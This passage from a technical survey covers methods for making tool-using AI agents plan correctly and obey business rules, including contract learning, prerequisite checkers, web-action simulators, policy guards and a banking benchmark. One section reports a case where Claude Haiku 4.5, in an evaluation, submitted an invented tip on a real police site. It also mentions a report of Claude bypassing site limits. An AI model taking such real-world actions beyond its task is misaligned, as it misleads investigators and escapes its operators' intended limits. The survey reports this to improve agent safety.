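| Documentation and traces | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The facts a tool requires are easy to recover because its input format practically lists them, but the facts it produces are harder. Several models read that the calendar search returns a list of events and put that in the contract, but the update tool needs the identifier of one event. No program could infer from those two contracts that the search has to come before the update. A trace resolves this by showing that the identifier appears after the search.

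The risk labels were correct only about two thirds of the time, even with documentation. This may be the most worrying result in the study for an agent that edits real records. Babu and Iyer recommend that a person review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share anything.

### Showing the agent only the next tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses the contracts in a filter called Causal Minimal Tool Filtering. Before each step, the filter searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, then shows the agent only the first tool in that sequence. The agent fills in the arguments and makes the call, and the filter searches again from the new state.

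Suppose a user asks to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The known facts are the date, a description of the event and the new time. The update tool also needs an event identifier, which only the search tool can supply, so the agent first gets only the search tool. Once it has the identifier, it gets the update tool. It never gets the tools for creating and deleting events, although they also concern the calendar.

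Four models attempted 102 calendar, email and file tasks with the same 100 tools, which returned prepared outputs. The filter used handwritten contracts. The alternatives were to show every tool, the tools whose descriptions best matched the request, every tool whose requirements were met, or every tool on the shortest path.

| Tools shown | Tools per step | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
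|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| All usable now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| All on the shortest path | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Next on the shortest path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

When the agent sees only one tool, it can't pick the wrong one, so the 99% mostly measures the search and the contracts. Showing the agent the rest of the path didn't lower the success rate. The gain also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task even when shown all 100 tools, so the filter only reduced their token use and wrong calls. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose from 48% to 94% with the filter.

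Agents did worse when shown only the usable tools than when shown all 100, which is odd because the correct next tool should always be among the usable ones. Babu and Iyer point out that a usable tool is not necessarily useful, but the full list contains the same useless tools. Perhaps the full list helped because it also included tools needed later. An agent that can see that the update tool needs an event identifier has a reason to look for one.

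When *Contract2Tool* replaced the hand-written contracts with ones Opus 4.8 had learned from documentation and traces, success fell only from 99.0% to 98.0%. This test used a slightly different group of four models, which averaged 77.5% with every tool visible. Babu and Iyer excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, from the average because it failed almost everything under every method.

The contracts were learned under favourable conditions, though. The traces came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, and the paper mentions no tasks set aside for testing. A company's logs would be patchier and might never include a rare but important effect. With Opus 4.8's contracts based on documentation alone, the filter showed the right tool at only 84.1% of steps and no tool at all at 7.8%. Tasks took nearly three steps on average, so these gaps would probably have made a good share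 of them impossible, since an agent can't use a hidden tool. Babu and Iyer suggest that a deployed filter should show a few extra tools when a call fails or the filter finds no path.

### Checking assumptions against the workspace

A contract describes what a tool needs in general. A coding agent that runs `python reproduce.py` also needs that file to be in the current folder at that moment, which it can confirm only by checking the folder.

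*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often coding agents make calls that rest on false assumptions. It examined 4,398 runs from a public 2024 collection in which SWE-agent tried to fix bugs in Python projects. Of the 120,801 calls in these runs, 9,595 (about one in thirteen) assumed something untrue. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. In 43% of these calls the agent was wrong about files or folders, and in 42% it was wrong about which Python modules or functions were available. Most of the rest were in the wrong format.

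Recovering from such a mistake typically took an agent 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the cases Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command successfully. They found the mistakes through error messages, so their count leaves out calls that rested on a false assumption but ran anyway.

StateMirror looks for these mistakes before the call runs, without using a language model. If φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that a call *a* takes for granted, and *s* is the current state of the workspace, the program computes

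H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

and reports the call if this set isn't empty. In one example, the agent is about to run a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. The program parses the script and extracts two conditions: that a package called `dvc` exists and that it provides something called `DVC`. It then reads the project's files without running anything. The package exists, but nothing in it has that name, so the agent gets a warning that identifies the missing item. If the program can't tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass.

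Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 human-labelled calls from four coding agents. They compared it with three language models given a summary of the workspace, and with a version that flagged every condition it extracted without checking any.

| Checker | Warnings that were right | Bad calls caught | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 94.0% | 72.2% | 1.5 ms |
| StateMirror without checking | 57.9% | 97.9% | 0.75 ms |
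| Kimi K3 | 77.1% | 44.5% | 16.8 s |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.4% | 53.5% | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 64.0% | 54.2% | 14.5 s |

The language models were at a disadvantage because they couldn't look inside folders. A model with read-only tools would surely have done better, but it would still have needed seconds for each call, and an agent makes dozens of calls per task. StateMirror's misses came mostly from conditions it failed to extract, such as a file name in a command's options. It caught only 53.2% of the bad calls from successful runs, because more of those depended on things that exist only while a program is running.

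In live use on 385 tasks, StateMirror issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls failed when the agent made them anyway. In a second live trial of 475 runs with a newer model, Qwen3.8, 79 runs included a call worth blocking. Shan and colleagues replayed each of these runs up to that call, blocked it and let the agent continue. Average time fell from 739 to 623 seconds and token use fell by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without the block.

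That saving applies only to the affected runs, about one in six. Across all 475 runs, it would be roughly 2% of the tokens if the affected runs were about as long as the others. False assumptions also seem less common than in the older runs, although the tasks differ and StateMirror misses some of them. For coding agents, checking prerequisites in advance is accurate and adds little overhead, but it prevents delays more than failures, because the agent would usually have seen an error message and recovered.

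StateMirror checks only what a call needs. A command that deletes the wrong folder passes every check as long as the folder exists, and produces no error message.

### Imagining the result of a click

An agent that uses websites can't always find out what a button does by pressing it and going back, because pressing it may have a side effect, such as placing an order or creating an account. WebDreamer, the system presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has a language model describe the likely result before the agent acts.

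At each step, WebDreamer works as follows:

1. A model looks at the current page and proposes several actions.
2. It discards the ones that are clearly irrelevant.
3. For each remaining action, a model acting as the simulator describes in a few sentences how the page would change.
4. Another model call rates each imagined result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages several such ratings.
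5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average and starts again from the real page that follows.

In symbols, with *o* as the current page, the agent chooses

a* = argmaxₐ score(sim(o, a))

In one example the agent has to choose between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a search box. "Electronics" gets the highest rating, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

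Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a plain agent that picks an action directly. On VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites that testers can reset, they also ran tree search, which tries real clicks and resets the site to go back. The other two benchmarks, one of which is Online-Mind2Web (2025), use live websites that testers can't reset. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

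| Agent | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

Over all 437 tasks, WebDreamer completed about 30 more than the plain agent. This difference is roughly 2.4 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real, although any one of GPT-4o's three gains could be due to chance. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scoring model rate the proposed actions directly. This brought only a small gain, which suggests that the simulated results contribute to the improvement beyond the scoring.

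Simulation roughly doubled or tripled the time per task. On the shopping site, the plain agent took 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786.

It is much less clear how accurate the predictions are, because Gu and colleagues never compared a predicted page with the real one. They took 141 situations in which they knew a correct action and at least one wrong one, and counted how often the correct action got the highest score. With GPT-4o as the simulator, this happened in 80.9% of situations, and in 52.3% of tasks it happened at every step. But ties count as correct, and they are likely on a scale with three values. A simulator so vague that every action got the same score would reach 100%.

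The results give reason to distrust this measure. Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o both score 80.9%, yet Qwen2-VL-7B as WebDreamer's simulator did no better than the plain agent on two of the three benchmarks. Dreamer-7B, which is the same small model trained on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their outcomes, scores only two points higher on the measure but does nearly as well as GPT-4o in actual use.

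WebDreamer still outperformed the plain agent when it simulated two or three steps instead of one, but by a smaller margin. The model tended to predict convenient next actions that the predicted page wouldn't offer, so every option began to look promising. This is a serious weakness for tasks like the shirt order, where WebDreamer could avoid the trap only if the simulator's description of the first step included the lock and the scoring model accounted for its consequences.

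The simulator may also be least accurate on irreversible actions, where prediction matters most. A program collected Dreamer-7B's training examples by clicking around the web more or less at random. It probably rarely completed a purchase or cancelled an account, so the training data would contain few irreversible results.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Gu and colleagues report whether the agent completed each task, but not what else it changed. To count unwanted changes, a benchmark needs a full record of the state. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has one. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and includes 750 tasks that take about ten calls on average. The agent writes code to operate the apps. When it finishes, a program checks the final database against conditions that people wrote for the task, and the agent passes only if all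 of them hold.

A condition of this kind can require either that something changed or that it stayed the same. If the task is to pay a friend back through Venmo, one condition could be that the payment exists and another that the agent made no other payment. Separate conditions give the agent more freedom than τ-bench, which accepts only one final database, but they detect an unwanted change only if one of them covers it. Both benchmarks check for unwanted changes after the agent has made them, which is harmless in a simulation.

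Real websites have no such database to inspect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the agent submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

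The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic says the cases it has found have had minimal real-world impact.

None of the methods above would reliably have stopped this call. The page existed and the form worked, so a prerequisite check would have passed. A simulator would probably have predicted a thank-you page, and a scoring model would have counted that as success, because the agent had set itself the task of filling in the form. A learned contract might have labeled the form high-risk, but those labels are often wrong.

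A useful prediction would have covered what happens beyond the website. The form sends tips to real investigators, who might spend time on an invented lead in a case with a grieving family, and the agent could not be sure of withdrawing the tip once it was sent. The agent also had a simpler reason to stop, since it presumably knew nothing about the murder beyond what it had read on the page.

According to Fortune, Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent in those tests therefore no longer has to predict which forms lead to real people.

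## Checking each call against the rules

Cutting an agent's web access prevents bad calls without relying on the agent's foresight. A company can similarly turn its business rules into guards, which are checks that run when the agent proposes a call and can block it. On this view, a language model's plan is only advice. The model may misread the policy, lose track of it in a long conversation or act on a customer's false claim, so any rule that matters belongs in code that checks every call.

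*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The evidence comes from the airline domain of τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out almost any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error, so nothing alerted the agent or its operator.

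Reddy and colleagues wrote four guards by hand. Each one reads the proposed call and the database, then allows or rejects the call. The guards raised GPT-4o-mini's pass^1 from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second experiment with 15 new runs per task. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the guards passed all 16 attempts, while those without them passed at most one, because a guard takes the booking time from the database rather than from the customer.

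Nearly all the gain came from the guard on cancellations. It blocked 161 calls, none of which belonged to a correct solution. The baggage guard blocked 42, of which 40 were correct. Guards brought no gain on the eight retail tasks tested, because the tools there already return an error for many forbidden calls.

### From a sentence to a guard

Writing guards by hand takes a programmer's time for every rule. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, have a language model write them instead. Their system, ToolGuard, works as follows for the airline's cancellation rule:

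1. A model reads the policy and the list of tools, and links each rule to the tools it governs. It links this rule to the cancellation tool and records the sentences that support it.
2. It writes examples of requests that comply with the rule and requests that break it. A customer may cancel an economy booking made 18 hours ago, but not an uninsured one made 36 hours ago.
3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes a function to pass them. It revises the function until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.
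4. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the function runs first. If it finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its decision.

The policy allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. After that, customers can always cancel business bookings, but they can cancel economy ones only if they have insurance that covers their reason. The agent also needs the customer's explicit confirmation. As a condition, this is

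allowed = confirmed ∧ (booked within 24 hours ∨ airline cancelled ∨ business ∨ (insured ∧ reason covered))

The function can look up the booking time, flight status, cabin and insurance with read-only tools. It also receives the conversation, where it can find the customer's reason and confirmation. For the uninsured economy booking made 36 hours ago, every condition in the brackets is false, so the function blocks the call even if the customer has confirmed.

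Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand for the generated code. Guards from the best model passed 82% of them on average when a person had linked the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The guards failed more often on permitted calls than on forbidden ones, because faulty code stopped some guards before they could approve the call.

ToolGuard raised pass^1 from 0.450 to 0.685 and pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500 on the 22 airline tasks in τ-bench where the customer's request breaks the policy. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 0.273. But the agent should usually refuse in these tasks, so a guard that blocked far too many calls could also have scored well.

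ToolGuard is now available to developers outside IBM through Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows. Langflow's documentation page, *Policies (Beta)*, describes ToolGuard as a component that generates guards from rules written in ordinary language.

### The same rule as a formula

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) turn the rules into logical formulas and check each call against them with the Z3 solver. Hao and colleagues used Z3 to find whole trip plans, but here it only checks proposed calls, one at a time.

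When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the values the formulas need, such as the cabin and the booking time. Z3 then checks whether all the formulas can be satisfied with the call permitted. If they can, the call runs. Otherwise, the program blocks the call and shows the agent a minimal set of conflicting conditions. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

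One early translation of the cancellation rule contained the formula

booked within 24 hours → allowed

This is true but incomplete. If the customer booked 36 hours ago, the left side is false, and the formula holds whether or not the cancellation is allowed. Z3 is therefore free to set "allowed" to true, and the forbidden call goes through. The formula has to work in both directions:

allowed ↔ (booked within 24 hours ∨ airline cancelled ∨ business ∨ (insured ∧ reason covered))

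Now if every condition on the right is false, "allowed" must be false too. This contradicts the requirement that the call be allowed, so Z3 finds no solution. People reading "can be cancelled within 24 hours" infer the missing "only" without noticing, so the formula has to state it explicitly for the solver.

Winston and colleagues tried four ways to translate the policy. When they asked a model to write the formulas directly, the code didn't run, and when they let it repair its errors, the code ran but left out many rules. The final version needed manual correction. The researchers found some of its gaps by running the same benchmark they later used for the test, so the results may look better than they would on new tasks.

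With GPT-4.1 as the agent on the 50 airline tasks, the share of mutating calls that were invalid fell from about half without the solver to 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct calls with the solver. Its overall success rate was similar in both cases but more consistent with the solver, falling by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4, compared with 40% without it.

### Blocking permitted changes

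Kang and colleagues tested the published ToolGuard guards and their own PolicyGuard on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the agent and four attempts per task. The table shows pass^1 for the 24 tasks with a forbidden change, the 26 with a permitted one, and all 50.

| System | Forbidden change prevented | Permitted change completed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.865 | 0.433 | 0.640 |
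| ToolGuard | 0.969 | 0.212 | 0.575 |
| PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.442 | 0.710 |

With ToolGuard, the agent prevented the forbidden change in ten more attempts out of 96, but completed the permitted change in 23 fewer out of 104. Both differences are more than two standard errors, though the drop in the overall score could be due to chance. The agent probably completed fewer permitted changes because ToolGuard's code tended to fail on permitted calls, as it did in the hand-written tests.

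Pass^4 doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only tasks that the agent completes in all four attempts. The overall score rises from 0.460 to 0.520 with ToolGuard. The agent completed five of the 26 permitted changes in all four attempts, with or without the guards. Without them, it also had 25 successes on permitted changes that it completed only some of the time, and just two of these remained with ToolGuard. A faulty guard tends to block the same legitimate change every time, but if the agent used to complete that change in three attempts out of four, blocking it doesn't lower pass^4.

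PolicyGuard's results show that checking calls doesn't have to block permitted changes, but PolicyGuard needs another model call for every check. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a similar verifier and found that conversations were 74% longer with it than with their own guards, which are plain code and take about three microseconds per decision.

NOMOS also compiles its guards from the written policy. A language model matches each rule to a condition from a fixed list and names the tools the rule should restrict. 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work if enforced as written. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could proceed past authentication.

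A simple program can find this fault without a solver or language model by checking that a condition never blocks the only tools that can make it true. The program also removes rules that depend on information the tool never receives and stops rules about customer confirmation from blocking lookups.

After these repairs, the share of the agent's mutating calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The agent was a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. Its airline pass^1 rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance, but its gains on pass^2 to pass^4 were clearer. In airline, it made a third as many mutating calls as before, mostly because the guards had stopped forbidden ones.

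Some faults survive these checks. Under the policy, customers can't change the flights on a basic economy booking but can upgrade the cabin, and the agent uses the same tool for both. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks this tool for every basic economy booking, including for legitimate upgrades. The researchers had made the same mistake in the hand-written rules they used to score the guards, and only a separate review of the refusals revealed it.

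### Calls in the wrong order

A correct guard can still leave the agent with a planning problem. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an airline task in which the agent has to upgrade a basic economy booking and then change its flights. The agent requested the flight change first. The guard rightly blocked the call, and the agent then had to work out for itself that the same call would be correct right after the upgrade.

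The shirt order is harder because the first call breaks no rule. Yu, Kim and Choi found this problem in their retail runs, where agents that changed the items first could no longer change the address, with or without the guards. Retail pass^1 was 52.4% without the guards and 50.2% with them, a difference well within chance.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a related gap, in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. For example, several payments might each stay within a limit that their total exceeds. A guard can catch this by keeping a running total. That doesn't help with the shirt order, where the guard has to detect the customer's other request. PolicyGuide's coverage theorem assumes that the guard detects it.

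### Asking the policy what is possible

A company can use the same rules to inform an agent's plan and then to check its calls. In *Beyond Denial*, Phil Windley (2026) demonstrates this with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and Cedar, a language for writing access policies.

Normally, a program gives Cedar a complete request, such as a particular agent writing to a particular file, and Cedar permits or denies it. Cedar can also evaluate a policy when part of the request is unknown, which is called partial evaluation. It fills in the known parts and returns whatever condition remains.

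In Windley's example, the agent has to create a file containing "Hello World!". The policy lets it write only in two temporary folders and forbids protected ones such as `/etc`. As a condition, with the file's path still unknown, this is

agent has access ∧ action is write ∧ (path in /tmp ∨ path in /var/tmp) ∧ path not in /etc

The first two parts are known and true, so they drop out. The last follows from the third, which leaves

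path in /tmp ∨ path in /var/tmp

The program adds this condition to the agent's prompt before the agent chooses a path. The agent then proposes `/tmp/hello.txt`, Cedar checks the complete request against the same policy, and the write succeeds. Without the planning step, the agent first tries to write to `/etc`, gets a refusal and has to try again in `/tmp`.

Windley presents this as a demonstration and reports no measurements. A developer could get the same result in this case by adding a sentence about the two folders to the prompt. Cedar's advantage is that the advice and the check come from the same policy, so changing the rules updates both. If the agent ignores the advice, the check still blocks the call.

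It would help less with the shirt order. If a shop wrote its retail policy in Cedar, queries about changing the address and changing the item would both return the condition that the order must be pending. Neither result would show that changing the item ends the pending status, because an access policy describes when an action is allowed, not what it does.

### What agents do with a refusal

A blocked call leaves the database intact, but the customer still needs an answer. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the guard kept rejecting GPT-4o-mini's calls, and the model failed all five attempts. Their guards always gave a reason, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block.

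In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this separately. They wrote τ²-bench's rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One version of the guard told the agent only that its call had not run. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| Measure | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
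|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later completed properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

When agents were told why a call was blocked, they repeated fewer blocked calls and more often met the missing requirement. The two-point gain in solved tasks could be chance. The rates in the last row are low partly because many of the blocked actions were forbidden outright, so the agent was right not to complete them.

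The guard could also suggest a correction. Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for small edits that would make a blocked call comply with the policy. It found such an edit for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong argument, usually changing the refund's destination to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so the agents never saw these suggestions.

Stronger models also struggle to correct themselves. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 tool-use tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint each. These include limits on the number of calls, required sequences of tools and rules about the final answer. A program checks every step and explains any violation. For example, if the model calls a tool too early, the program rejects the call and lists the tools that must come first.

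All nine models broke a constraint in more than half the cases, and none solved more than 20% of the tasks without a violation. After feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations. The other models each corrected less than 60%, including OpenAI's o3, which corrected only 18.6%.

The feedback still helped, but some models used it better than others. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14.8% of tasks without a violation and 34.2% when corrected violations were allowed. GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes but recovered from fewer of them, so its score rose only from 18.2% to 24.5%. Learning the rules before acting would therefore help an agent like GPT-5.2 more than one like Claude Opus 4.6, which can learn some of them from refusals.

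Many of the violations involved limits on tool calls or the content of the final answer, so the totals are weaker evidence about business rules and prerequisites. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better. More thinking helped four of the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, correct more of their violations, but the others did not improve and some did worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra reasoning to persist with an approach that the feedback had already rejected.

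## Planning when the rules must first be found

The methods described so far start with the rules already in a prompt, a graph or a program. In many companies, an agent would first have to search for the rules, because they are spread across hundreds of documents that refer to one another. The agent can't make a complete plan at the start of a conversation because it doesn't yet know which constraints the plan has to meet. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) added a simulated bank to the τ-bench family to test how agents cope with this.

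### A bank with 698 documents

The bank's documents total about 195,000 tokens and cover 21 product categories. Some list fees and interest rates for customers, and others set out internal procedures, such as the checks to make before closing a credit card. The agent's prompt contains only general instructions, including how to verify a customer's identity.

The agent also has to find most of its tools. It starts with 14, and the documents mention another 51. To use one of those 51, it must find the tool's name in a document, unlock the tool and then call it. Some tools are for the customer, so the agent has to hand them over and explain how they work.

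The benchmark has 97 tasks, which require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The longest takes 33 calls. As in the older domains, a program checks the final database. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to study how agents learn from experience, only one task needs a language model as judge. Many procedures require the agent to record what it has done, so checking the final database reveals some skipped steps that it would miss in τ-bench's retail domain.

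### Four requests in the wrong order

In one task, a customer called Jordan Chen has just formed a company and makes four requests, in this order:

1. Close a Bronze savings account.
2. Open a business checking account.
3. Close an Evergreen checking account.
4. Open a new personal savings account.

Two rules from separate documents make this order fail. The bank won't open business checking for anyone who has an account with the status "closed", so the first request blocks the second. To open savings, a customer must already have an account at least 14 days old. Without the Evergreen account, Chen has only a 12-day-old account, so the third request blocks the fourth. Only 5 of the 24 possible orders satisfy both rules.

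This is the shirt order on a larger scale. Closing Evergreen deletes a fact that a later action needs, and closing either account adds a fact that must be absent. A successful run goes like this:

1. The agent verifies Chen's identity and records the verification. If it forgets the record, the final database is wrong.
2. It unlocks the account lookup and uses it to see which accounts Chen has.
3. It reads the rules for opening accounts before it closes anything. An agent that looks up only the first request may see no reason to wait.
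4. It explains the new order. Chen objects that closing the old accounts first is more logical, and an agent that gives in will fail.
5. It asks what Chen needs from the business account. Chen wants no monthly fee and no minimum balance, so the agent opens the type called Navy Blue. Any other type gives a wrong final state.
6. It chooses and opens the savings account in the same way.
7. It moves the money out of the Bronze account and closes it, then does the same with Evergreen.

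In another task, a customer asks to close a credit card because of its annual fee, but the correct plan ends with the card still open. The agent checks for disputes, replacement cards on order and the age of the account, and finds an unpaid balance of $75, which she has to pay before the card can be closed. It then looks for earlier attempts to close the card, asks for her reason and records it. The procedure for complaints about fees allows the agent to waive the fee for a year if the customer has been with the bank for at least two years. The agent offers her the waiver, and she accepts.

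### Finding rules and applying them

The first results were poor. The table gives percentage scores for agents that searched the documents with command-line tools, on average the best search method, and for a control in which the agent received exactly the documents it needed.

| Model | pass^1, searching | pass^1, documents given | pass^4, searching | pass^4, documents given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
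| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5 | 32.7 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 | 9.3 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 33.8 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 36.3 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7 | 33.3 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6 | 15.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

No agent passed more than about 40% of the tasks even with the right documents in front of it. A rough calculation separates the two difficulties. If an agent has to find the rules and then apply them, its success rate is

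P(success) ≈ P(finds enough) × P(success with the right documents)

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 0.247, about 0.62 times its rate with perfect search (0.397). For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the success rate was 0.255, about 0.78 times its rate with perfect search (0.327). On this estimate, perfect search would have removed about a fifth of Opus's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's, so applying the rules is the larger obstacle for both.

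To apply the rules, the agent still has to get the right facts from the customer, compare products and make a long series of calls without a mistake. An agent that got each of ten steps right 91% of the time would complete only 39% of such tasks, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that the agent misreads most rules. Faults in the benchmark probably explain few of the failures. Two reviewers worked through every task by hand, and Shi and colleagues found that the simulated customer made a serious error in only 4 of 194 conversations.

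Having to search for the rules reduces reliability across repeated attempts proportionally more than it reduces average success. When Opus was given the documents, it solved about two thirds as many tasks in all four attempts as it did in an average single attempt. When it had to search for them, the ratio was well under half, presumably because its searches found different rules from one attempt to the next.

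When GPT-5.2 was given the documents containing the rules, turning reasoning on raised its score from 15.7% to 32.7%, though about two thirds of attempts still failed. This is clearer evidence that reasoning helps an agent apply written rules than OpenAI's telecom result, because much of the telecom work is diagnosing a phone.

Putting all the rules in the prompt did not work. The best score with all 698 documents included was about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching. Agents given no documents scored about 2%, mostly because two tasks only test whether they say that they can't find something.

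Finding more of the right documents didn't guarantee a higher pass rate either. With the same keyword search, Opus found 59% of the documents it needed and passed 17.8% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 found 44% and passed 24.5%. Neither adding a second model to rank the search results nor returning 20 documents per search instead of 10 significantly changed the pass rate.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. About 14.5% of the failures came from misjudging how products interact, for example choosing a savings account for its promotional bonus when another had a higher rate overall. About 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. In one of these tasks, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. The paper doesn't report how many tasks depend on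 order, so the 5% doesn't show how often agents get the order wrong when it matters.

### Scores since the launch

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% on pass^1 and 20.6% on pass^4, according to Sierra's updated results page, *τ-knowledge*. Some of that gain may come from the test conditions, since the newer runs used the maximum reasoning effort and let each model choose between keyword search, search by meaning and the command line.

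Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, reported higher scores in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December. Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The newest models may be missing, because in September Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with a broader test of office work.

The leading agents now do better when they have to search for the documents than any agent did at launch when given the right ones. Better search alone could not have taken the launch models past 40%, so agents must have become better at applying the rules. Without a new run of the control, in which the documents are supplied, it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from finding the rules and how many from applying them.

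### Constraints that appear when a plan breaks them

A bank's agent can search for a rule before acting. But in *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 307 household tasks, the agent learns of a constraint only by proposing a plan that breaks it.

Suppose the task is to get the wrinkles out of a suit. The agent proposes ironing it. A simulated user replies that there is no iron at home (a world constraint) and that she worries about tools that produce a lot of heat (a user constraint). The agent then writes a new plan, and the exchange continues until a plan violates no constraints or the turns run out. It also ends if the agent goes two turns in a row without uncovering a new constraint, because by then it is usually repeating known mistakes.

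To create the constraints, Liu and colleagues had several models plan each task, then prohibited the tools those plans used, so the obvious solutions are usually unavailable. Tasks at the middle difficulty have an average of about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. A plan passes if it satisfies every constraint and its average score from three model judges is at least 4 out of 5 on each of feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

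| Model | Ends with a plan that breaks no constraint | Passes | Known constraints broken again, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% | 0.80 |

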